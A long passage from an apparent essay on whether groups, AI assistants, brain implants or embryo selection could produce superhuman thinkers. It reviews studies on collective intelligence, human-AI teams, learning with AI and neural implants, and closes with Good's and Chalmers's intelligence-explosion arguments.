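The burden also affects the rate definition. In Jones's model, people with narrower knowledge have fewer useful ideas, which lowers φ, the exponent for how existing knowledge affects further discovery. This gives one reason progress failed to speed up as the number of researchers grew, even if as many good ideas remained to be found. Jones mentions faster transfer of knowledge between generations as another possible escape, but thinks it "probably faces physiological limits". The chemist's implant removes those limits. If everyone had one, the main benefit to the world might be that researchers no longer had to specialise more and more narrowly, at least for a time.

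### Whether a group counts as a thinker

Hanson argued in 1998 that one person may be able to handle only so much complexity, but that humanity as a whole has no such limit. Groups already understand things that none of their members understands, and manage systems that no one person could. He therefore saw no reason to accept Vinge's view that progress would stop without superhuman minds.

*Science beyond individual understanding* (Nielsen, 2008) contrasts Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding with the classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry in mathematics. Hubble could master everything his discovery depended on, from the telescope to the physics, but nobody can do this for the classification, whose proof took about 100 mathematicians and 500 journal articles between 1955 and 1983. Nielsen expected that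 nobody would be able to master everything behind the discovery of the Higgs particle either. Physicists announced that discovery four years later, in papers with thousands of authors.

Nielsen means that no individual understands the whole justification for believing in the Higgs particle, though many people understand what it is. He also excludes cases where the missing knowledge is only routine detail. For example, nobody has memorised the human genome, but one person can understand all the methods that scientists used to read it. The proof about finite groups is different because it contains too many separate deep ideas for one person to learn.

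Something that understands such a proof better than any individual has some claim to be a superhuman thinker. There is some evidence that groups have a general ability of their own. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, just as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the other parts. The average and highest intelligence of a group's members only weakly predicted the group's performance. Other psychologists have questioned how strong this pattern is, and small groups solving puzzles are very different from the hundred mathematicians.

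Bostrom defined collective superintelligence more strictly, as a system of smaller minds whose combined performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Present-day firms and universities are current cognitive systems, so no ordinary specialist team can meet the definition just by being better than one person.

### The objection from language and writing

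If a group only has to surpass an individual, the definition applies to much of history. Language let people combine what each had learned. Writing let them learn from people who had died, and markets let them use the knowledge of strangers. Nielsen illustrates how markets do this with a Russian official who, two years after the Soviet Union broke up, asked the economist Paul Seabright who was in charge of London's bread supply. Nobody was, because prices carried what millions of farmers, bakers and shoppers knew. Language, writing and markets each made groups far more capable, so each may have been a singularity.

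One reply is to accept this, as Damien Sullivan did when he said that the singularity had already happened. For language, the conclusion is not absurd. Vinge's closest analogy was the rise of humankind among the animals, and Hanson thought that general language, combined with many practical skills, had made the "continuing human explosion" possible. The conclusion is harder to accept for writing, because by a common estimate only about one person in eight could read in 1820, some five thousand years after writing began.

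The objection makes the definition much less useful, though it does not refute it, since there is no contradiction in saying that there have been several singularities. People announce a singularity because they expect a sudden transformation, and these earlier gains in collective ability took centuries or millennia to have their full effects. If those gains count as singularities, the arrival of another superhuman thinker gives no reason to expect a faster change. Anyone who expects one needs a further argument about the size or speed of the gain.

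Bostrom avoids the problem by changing the standard of comparison. He suggested that humanity today might already approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and that language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, each brought a comparably large gain. None of this counts as superintelligence by today's standards, but those standards are also much harder for an individual to meet. The tenfold learner would have to outperform the best universities and companies, not just the best scientist, and knowing ten subjects would not be nearly enough.

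Another way to exclude ordinary teams is to require a single mind, though the line between one mind and several is not obvious. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, while speech carries around 39 bits of information a second, according to a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. If links between people became as fast as links within a brain, a team might gradually turn into one thinker, and Vinge did list large computer networks among his routes to the singularity. But no present-day team comes close to this, so the distinction is still useful despite the borderline cases. Requiring a single mind is also more informative in the chemist's case, because it focuses on what changes when knowledge that used to be spread over ten people is all in one.

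### An economy of specialists

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital currency, thought the modern economy was evidence against the idea of a single general intelligence. Its productivity comes from extreme specialisation, and in his view computers had developed in the same way. They took over arithmetic first, then logic, accounting, linear algebra and typesetting. Each went through its own period of very rapid growth, but intelligence in general did not. He also doubted that people have general intelligence, since many animals and machines can do things that the human mind cannot. He expected specialised machines to beat a general intelligence easily in the market, even if one existed.

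Large language models have weakened this last prediction. The same model can write programs, translate letters and summarise medical research, and companies pay for it even though specialised software exists for many of these jobs. His argument about cost still applies to many tasks, since there is little reason to use a language model to add up a column of figures when a calculator is available. But a general system can also use the calculator, so general and specialised tools need not compete.

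Szabo's argument suggests that an employer with ten separate jobs would do better to hire ten specialists than one tenfold learner. She knows as much as all of them, but she can work on only one job at a time. Her advantage is in work that requires several kinds of knowledge at once, and the value of that advantage depends on how badly teams do such work.

### What groups lose

Jones assumes that teams form and operate without cost. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that this cost is the main limit on specialisation. Adam Smith had argued that the limit is the size of the market, because a narrow specialist needs enough customers. Becker and Murphy replied that a large city has many paediatricians who do much the same work, even though it has enough patients for them to specialise further. They attributed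 this to the difficulty of combining specialists, who may misunderstand one another, leave work to others, or hold up a project to get a larger share of the rewards.

A simple version of their model shows how this works. Suppose that in a team of n specialists, each member produces 10√n units because everyone can concentrate on a narrower task, but loses n units to coordination. The net output per member is

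10√n − n

Output after subtracting coordination is 9 for someone working alone and peaks at 25 when the team has 25 members. Coordination uses up half of what the members produce at that size, and all of it when there are 100 members. If new knowledge raised the benefit of specialising by a fifth, the best team would have 36 members, which agrees with Jones's finding that teams grow as knowledge accumulates.

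Suppose each tenfold learner can do the work of ten specialisms as well as a specialist, and loses nothing by switching between them. Three of them could cover all 25 specialisms. If coordination costs depend only on the number of people, each would lose 3 units instead of 25, and net output per person would rise from 25 to 47. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that broad knowledge can raise output without anyone reasoning better.

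Groups can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Nielsen points out that a market can combine people's mistakes as well as their knowledge, and that prices crash when the mistakes come to light. He worries that something similar could happen in science when nobody can check a whole result. After mathematicians announced the classification of the finite simple groups in 1983, they found at least one serious gap in the proof, which took a further 1,300 pages to repair. A person who could hold the entire proof in mind might have noticed the gap sooner, though people also miss gaps in short proofs.

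A group may also fail to notice what its members jointly know. The information scientist Don Swanson found the best-known example in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Some medical papers reported that people with the syndrome tend to have unusually thick blood and blood cells that clump easily. Others reported that fish oil thins blood, reduces clumping and relaxes blood vessels. The researchers in the two areas did not cite one another, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help with Raynaud's syndrome.

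Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", because every part of the argument was already in a library. The suggestion was partly right. In a controlled trial of 32 patients, published in 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues found that fish oil helped patients tolerate cold if their condition occurred by itself, but not if their symptoms came from another disease.

The number of pairs of fields that may have such undiscovered links between them grows faster than the number of fields. Ten fields form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and a thousand form almost half a million. If the number of fields grows by 5.08 per cent a year, the number of pairs doubles about every seven years. Even if the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the number of fields, the number of pairs per researcher doubles every 14 years.

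A person who had read both sets of papers would have had a better chance of seeing the link with fish oil than two specialists who never met. But Swanson, who was not a medical researcher, found it by searching for sets of papers that might be relevant to each other, which did not require a larger brain. His success shows that groups leave valuable connections unmade, and that one person with a good search method can make some of them. The tenfold learner would have a particular advantage with connections that nobody can find by searching, for example because the two fields describe the same idea in completely different words.

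### Whether AI reverses specialisation

AI systems could reduce specialisation or increase it. If an assistant gives a chemist reliable help with statistics, she may no longer need a statistician on her team, and each person's field can become wider. But if assistants make it easier for specialists to work together, by translating their terms or keeping track of a project, the model of coordination costs predicts larger teams whose members do narrower work. In the earlier example, halving the coordination cost raises the best team size from 25 to 100.

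The clearest evidence of widening comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In it, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups proposed more balanced solutions when they used it. The assistant seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have known. However, the exercise was short, and judges scored proposals rather than finished products.

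*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* offers similar evidence from science. It found that researchers who used language models went on to read and cite more varied work, including books and less-cited papers. Varied references are only weak evidence of wider knowledge, since people can cite papers they barely understand.

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (2026) found narrowing across science as a whole. They examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and the scientists who did it engaged less with one another's work. Evans and his colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards topics with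 plenty of data. Many of the papers predate chat assistants, so the result may not apply to research done with chat assistants. Scientists who adopt AI also probably differ from others in ambition and resources.

These findings are compatible because the Procter & Gamble experiment measured what individuals could do on an assigned task, while Hao and colleagues measured which topics scientists chose. An assistant can make every researcher more versatile and still lead them all to the same few problems, leaving them no more likely than before to connect two neglected fields. There is no clear sign yet that AI is replacing human collaborators, since the co-authorship trends that Bekkerman and colleagues traced had mostly continued.

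## What tools, implants and genetic selection do to a person's capacity

Vinge wrote that the team of a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. An examiner would normally test the person alone, and would disqualify her for using a computer. Under the capacity definition, it matters whether we assess the person or the team, because the team might count as a superhuman thinker even if the person alone is an ordinary PhD.

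### The extended mind

The best-known argument for counting the pair comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In *The extended mind* (1998), they imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Otto's notebook does the same job for him, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he opened the notebook.

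Philosophers call the rule behind this the parity principle. Under this principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head. Clark and Chalmers apply it to the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. Most people would accept that a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer does was part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be different just because it is outside her skull.

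Clark and Chalmers did not think that every tool counts as part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, easily finds things in it, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were unsure whether this last condition was necessary. They expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions for most people.

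The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that a tool can be closely coupled to a mind without being part of it, just as the heart pumps blood through the kidneys but doesn't filter it. In their view, thinking requires states with their own meaning, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people read it that way.

Clark and Chalmers had already answered a simpler objection, that real thinking must be portable and people can lose their tools. They replied that people also temporarily lose the use of their brains when they are asleep or drunk. A resource only has to be generally available when its owner needs it, as a slide rule was for an engineer who always wore one on his belt.

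Inga can also remember something without trying to, which matters for knowledge capacity. When a friend mentions a painter, she may suddenly remember the exhibition, but Otto has to think of opening his notebook. Many of the people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments needed a hint to make a connection like this, and a larger notebook would not have given them one. An AI assistant might, since it can suggest a connection that its user never asked about.

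Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and other things, and should judge AI's promise and dangers with this in mind. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he expected people to extend their minds routinely through more personalised AI. But according to New Scientist, he also worries about people who depend on online services that may become unavailable.

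A present-day assistant is a doubtful case under the 1998 conditions. It may be always at hand and easy to use, but its user cannot have already accepted the answer to a new question, because the answer did not exist. The conditions also require automatic acceptance, which Otto can give his notebook because he wrote it. An assistant can be wrong about things its user cannot check, so a careful user would withhold the trust needed to make it part of her mind. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate term for drawing and writing with generative AI, on the grounds that the system also helps to shape what the person intends to make.

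Two observers might agree about everything Otto can do with and without his notebook, yet disagree about whether it is part of his mind. That dispute would be largely about words. For a person who works with AI, we need to establish how well she performs with the tool, how well she performs after losing access to it, and how much she adds to what the tool can do alone.

### What the pair achieves and what the person adds

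*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People working with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would beat about 74 per cent of unassisted people.

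But on average, the pairs of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one of the experiments. Both tasks used the same kind of display and the same pool of participants.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

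In the hotel review task, AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but working with people lowered the AI's accuracy by 4. In the bird task, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The full set of experiments fits this explanation, because the pair beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were stronger than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

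The results also depended on the kind of task. Pairs showed a loss when they chose between fixed options. They seemed to gain a little when they created something, such as a text or a picture, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, describes this as positive synergy in content creation, which is a stronger claim than those figures support.

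Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in these the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so the exact figures may change. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so probably few of them used the newest models.

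As chess programs have improved, people using them have come to play better than ever while contributing almost nothing themselves. In 1993 Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to find out what a person could add. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters. They used three ordinary computers and were skilled at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have since become so strong that even a grandmaster can seldom improve on their choice of move.

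Both reviews left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could attempt alone, because such tasks have no solo result to compare with the pair's. Long research projects may often be tasks of this kind, so people may add more to them than they did on average in the reviewed studies.

### What remains after the tool has gone

A tool that raises someone's performance may improve her own ability, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023 and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, the students practised and then took an exam without help.

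One group of students practised with only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Both systems ran on GPT-4. During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base than with the textbook alone, and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, but they did not keep their large advantage from practice.

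GPT-4 greatly improved the students' practice grades, but the exam showed that it had not greatly increased their mathematical ability, and that some students had learned less because they had relied on it to solve problems for them.

Later experiments have found similar losses. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, and about half of the participants had AI help at first. Everyone answered the last three questions unaided. Those who had started with AI got 76 per cent of them right, compared with 89 per cent for the others, and they also skipped more questions. Since the test came straight after the AI was removed, part of the difference may have been a temporary loss of patience. The paper's earlier experiments found the same pattern in mathematics.

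Other designs have improved people's own skills:

- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people hints on algebra and statistics. Those who received ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than people without hints, and about as much as those with hints from human tutors.
- *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial with 968 people who practised empathic communication while an AI system judged and guided them. Their skill rose by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to take an average person past about 84 per cent of the others.
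- A tutor based on GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, chose and adapted problems for each student and raised final test scores by 0.15 standard deviations, according to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*.

In the trial on empathy, the learner did the work and the AI commented on it, whereas GPT Base would do the work if a student asked. Who does the work seems to matter more than how capable the model is. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined many studies, found no significant difference between versions of the model, though the versions it discusses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

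Experts may benefit too. In 2025 Clark cited a study of the board game Go by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed the best human players, the professionals' moves became better and more original. Professionals play without a computer at the board, so they had to remember what they had learned from the programs. But this was a comparison over time, and other changes in how professionals train may have helped.

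### The skill to check the machine

What a person adds to an AI system depends partly on whether she can tell when it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire that skill while working with AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

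The assisted group averaged about half marks and the other group about two thirds, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to correct them, which probably taught them what to look for. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, since some people spent several minutes writing their questions.

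Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI. Four people who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and corrected their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86 per cent. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the best learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. The study covers only about an hour's work. But if the effect lasts, people who delegate most will be least able to catch the machine's mistakes, and so will contribute less when they work with it.

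### The assisted researcher

Suppose a chemist works with an AI system that has a specialist's knowledge of ten sciences. She can use it to answer questions in all ten, much as the chemist with the implant can. If the system is always available, an observer who sees only their answers may not be able to tell the two chemists apart.

The difference appears when the system is switched off, because the woman with the assistant then knows one science, perhaps with some additions. She may have learned a good deal about the other nine if she usually asked for explanations and tested herself, but if she usually asked for answers, she may even be a slightly worse chemist than before. Neither result would make her a thinker beyond the human level, so she does not qualify on her own under the capacity definition.

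Whether a researcher and her AI system qualify depends on how good their work is, but a superhuman result would not by itself show that AI had amplified a human. In the hotel-review task, people with AI scored far above people without it, but the AI would have scored higher alone. If the same were true of research, any superhuman thinker would be the AI system, and the researcher would be making its work worse. To call this intelligence amplification, one would have to show that she contributes something the system lacks, such as a better choice of problem or the ability to spot results that cannot be right.

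She also has to be able to judge the assistant's answers independently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI systems may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. A chemist who learned most of her biology from the assistant would have trouble noticing its errors in biology.

The tenfold learner's knowledge is in her own brain, so an assistant could make someone a tenfold learner only by teaching, and cannot do it by storing facts or looking them up. The gain of 0.98 standard deviations is impressive for a single skill, but it leaves most people within the existing range of human learners. No trial has shown anyone learning whole subjects ten times as fast as the best students do.

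### What implants can carry

A direct link to the brain might let a person get information faster than by reading or asking. In 1993, Vinge thought that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. He suggested that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a vast web of precisely placed electrodes and a detailed knowledge of how vision works.

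Implants have since let paralysed people move cursors, speak and type, all at rates well below 100 bits per second. By Neuralink's figures, the first person to receive its implant, Noland Arbaugh, moved a cursor at up to 8 bits per second in 2024, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease had been speaking through an implant at home for nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. In 2026, Justin Jude and colleagues reported that a paralysed man had typed 22 words a minute by attempting to move his fingers. Neuralink reported that 21 people were in its trials in January 2026.

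Text is highly predictable, so each letter carries only about one bit of new information, and 56 words a minute is roughly 5 bits per second and 22 words a minute is roughly 2. But Vinge may have been thinking of ordinary computer text, which uses eight bits for each character. By that measure, 100 bits per second is about 150 words a minute, the speed of normal speech, and the man in California has reached more than a third of that speed.

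All of these devices carry information out of the brain, but learning requires getting information in. The clearest recent success at that is PRIMA, an implant with 378 light-sensitive pixels that sits under the retina. It stimulates the remaining nerve cells of people who have lost their central vision to a common disease of old age. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. The implant restored only part of normal sight, with far less detail than a healthy eye provides.

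Vinge thought it would be much harder to add a fast connection alongside the brain's existing ones. He wrote that just putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested that the grid might work if it were there while the brain formed, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. Jia Liu's laboratory at Harvard reported such an experiment in 2025. The researchers placed a soft mesh of electrodes on the flat sheet of cells that becomes a tadpole's brain. As the sheet folded up, it carried the mesh inside, and the tadpoles developed normally. The mesh recorded brain cell activity but gave the animals no new abilities.

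### What the brain can take in

A faster connection would help only if the brain could use what came through it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that people process close to 10 bits per second whether they are typing, playing video games, memorising cards or solving a Rubik's cube. A typist at 120 words a minute, for example, produces ten characters a second, each carrying about one bit. This figure is lower than the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues found for speech, mainly because Zheng and Meister allowed for more of the predictability of language.

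Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that one human retina sends about 10 million bits per second to the brain, ten times what Vinge hoped to get from the optic nerve. If a person can deliberately use only 10 bits per second, one eye already supplies a million times that, and an extra optic nerve would not help her learn chemistry. Zheng and Meister concluded that a telephone would serve as well as a high-speed implant. Bostrom had similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body, without surgery.

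The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the estimate in 2025, arguing that the brain handles much more than 10 bits per second when it controls the body, for example to keep its balance. Their objection applies more to the brain as a whole than to study, where people take in ideas one after another. If Zheng and Meister are roughly right about study, the tenfold learner would have to take in about 100 bits per second. Her eyes could easily deliver that, so the part of the brain that turns experience into lasting knowledge would have to change.

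The chemist's implant would have to do much more. If a science takes ten years to master at 2,000 hours a year, nine sciences take 180,000 hours. A month of sixteen-hour days has 480 hours, so she learned about 375 times as fast as an ordinary student.

A few experiments have tried to improve memory itself, in patients who already had electrodes in their brains, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a region essential to forming memories, when patients successfully remembered pictures. Playing similar patterns back improved later performance by about 35 per cent. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated a different region only when a computer predicted that the patient would forget a word, and recall improved by about 15 per cent. But when Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated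 the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients, the patients' memory got worse.

These experiments compared patients with themselves, and many people with severe epilepsy have poor memories to begin with, so a gain of 35 per cent may bring them closer to the average. No published trial has shown an implant raising learning or memory above the normal human range, or enabling anyone to acquire a body of knowledge without studying it. Implants have therefore made no progress yet towards the tenfold learner, though doctors have good reasons to develop them for their patients.

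### Selecting embryos

Vinge's fourth route was biology, and its most practical version so far is embryo selection. A couple has several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the couple chooses the one with the highest predicted intelligence. The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants. Nobody changes any genes, so the same parents could have had this child by chance.

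In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gain. With a few assumptions, the expected number of extra IQ points is

gain = i × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score can predict from the genes' own effects. The formula divides by 2 because the scores of embryos from the same parents vary about half as much as those of unrelated people. The factor i is how far the best of several embryos stands above their average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

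| R² | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.9 points | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The last row gives Shulman and Bostrom's figures, since their assumption about how much embryos vary is equivalent to an R² of 50 per cent. They asked what selection could achieve with very good prediction. The table also shows diminishing returns, because going from ten embryos to a hundred adds fewer points than the first ten provide. Most couples have far fewer than ten to choose from, and some of the chosen embryos would fail to develop into a child.

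Actual prediction is much weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) simulated embryo selection with real genomes and the scores then available, and found that the best of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 points, close to the top row. They also tested height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families.

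Scores have improved since then, but figures from the general population exaggerate their value for choosing between siblings. Parents pass on genes and provide a home, so a score can predict a child's results partly because it reflects the family she grew up in. Saskia Selzam and colleagues (2019) found that predictions of cognitive traits were about 60 per cent stronger between families than within them. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so only the weaker, within-family prediction is relevant to choosing between them.

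Companies that sell the tests make larger claims. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American firm, Heliospect Genomics, was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points and charging up to $50,000 to test a hundred embryos. That gain is plausible with a hundred embryos if the score is about as accurate as in the middle row. But nobody has yet compared selected children with their siblings, and the children will not be old enough to test reliably for years.

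Even on the optimistic figures, selection would fall far short of producing the tenfold learner. If it added 11.5 IQ points to a child of average parents, she would score higher than about 78 per cent of people and learn more easily than she otherwise would have. She would still forget things, need years to master a science, and probably be in her late twenties before she began independent research. Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger gains only from repeating the selection over several generations.

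Genetic selection would have a greater effect on a whole population than on any one child. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child gained 11.5 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about one in 78 would, more than nine times as many. With the gain of about 2.6 points possible today, it would be one in 425. In the growth model, this would raise c, the average capacity of researchers, a generation after selection began, without producing anyone whose capacity is outside the existing human range.

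## Whether a gain in capacity must lead to further gains

Repeating embryo selection for ten generations could raise intelligence a long way, but that would not by itself meet the feedback definition, which requires each gain to bring about the next. The same clinic could run the same procedure each time without any contribution from the chosen children. To meet the definition, the children would have to grow up and find a better enhancement sooner than ordinary scientists would have. The tenfold learner does not qualify on her own, however much she knows, because her enhancement is a single gain. The self-improving line may qualify, depending on how much each generation adds.

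### Good's argument and its human version

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. From this he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

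An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, because Good's definition of ultraintelligence already includes design. For an explosion to follow, someone must also build the machines, each new machine must be better at designing machines as well as better in other ways, and the improvements must not shrink. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, every machine would still design a better one, but the series would level off.

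The human version that Yudkowsky proposed, in which people with brain-computer interfaces design better ones, starts from a weaker premise, because an enhanced person is not by definition better at everything. The chemist with the implant has mastered ten sciences, but she might still be worse at designing implants than a good team of engineers. But Yudkowsky's strong claim does supply the condition missing from Good's argument, which is that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. A nuclear chain reaction likewise grows only if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split.

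### The multiplier

Suppose that each gain produces k times as much further gain. A first gain of g units leads to one of kg, then k²g, and so on. After n rounds the total is

g(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If k is below 1, this total never exceeds g/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, it has no upper limit. The table shows what happens after a first gain of 10 units.

| k | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
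|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | unlimited |
| 1.1 | 159 | unlimited |

The total eventually levels off only if k is below 1, but the early rounds hardly differ between values just below 1 and just above it. After ten rounds, the total is about 96 units at k = 0.99 and about 105 at k = 1.01. Someone who saw only those rounds could not easily tell a process that will level off at 1,000 units from one that will grow without limit. A process that levels off may still go very far first, since 1,000 units is a hundred times the first gain.

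A gain counts towards k only if an earlier gain caused it. Suppose a company releases a better implant every five years, but unenhanced engineers do all the design work and would have finished on the same dates if nobody had ever worn an implant. Then k is zero, even though each model improves on the last. To estimate k for the self-improving line, one would have to compare its progress with what ordinary researchers would have achieved in the same time.

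### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He used "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for artificial intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless something prevents these systems from using their abilities to create others.

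The argument depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledged that this might fail. A 10 per cent increase might yield only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. With each gain half the last (k = 0.5), intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it started, even with compounding.

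The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. If a measure rises from 100 to 110, 121 and then 133.1, each gain is a tenth larger than the last and k is 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the same four systems are equally far apart and k is 1. Other scales would make the gains shrink. Chalmers replied that the argument needs a measure close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and suggested defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of the human level, such as a hundredfold. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. The feedback definition therefore shares the earlier difficulty of saying what "ten times as intelligent" means.

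Chalmers also considered starting with enhanced human brains. He thought the enhancement might be genetic, pharmacological, surgical or even educational, or come from surrounding a brain with better technology, as in the extended mind. Because he set the baseline at present human standards and counted people with implants as partly artificial, a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant could be AI+. Such people might find enhancements that nobody today could.

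But he expected enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose other limits. He thought people would at some point either replace the biological core or design wholly new systems. The multiplier k might be above 1 for the first few generations of enhanced people and then fall below it. In that case, enhanced people could start an explosion that other kinds of mind would continue.

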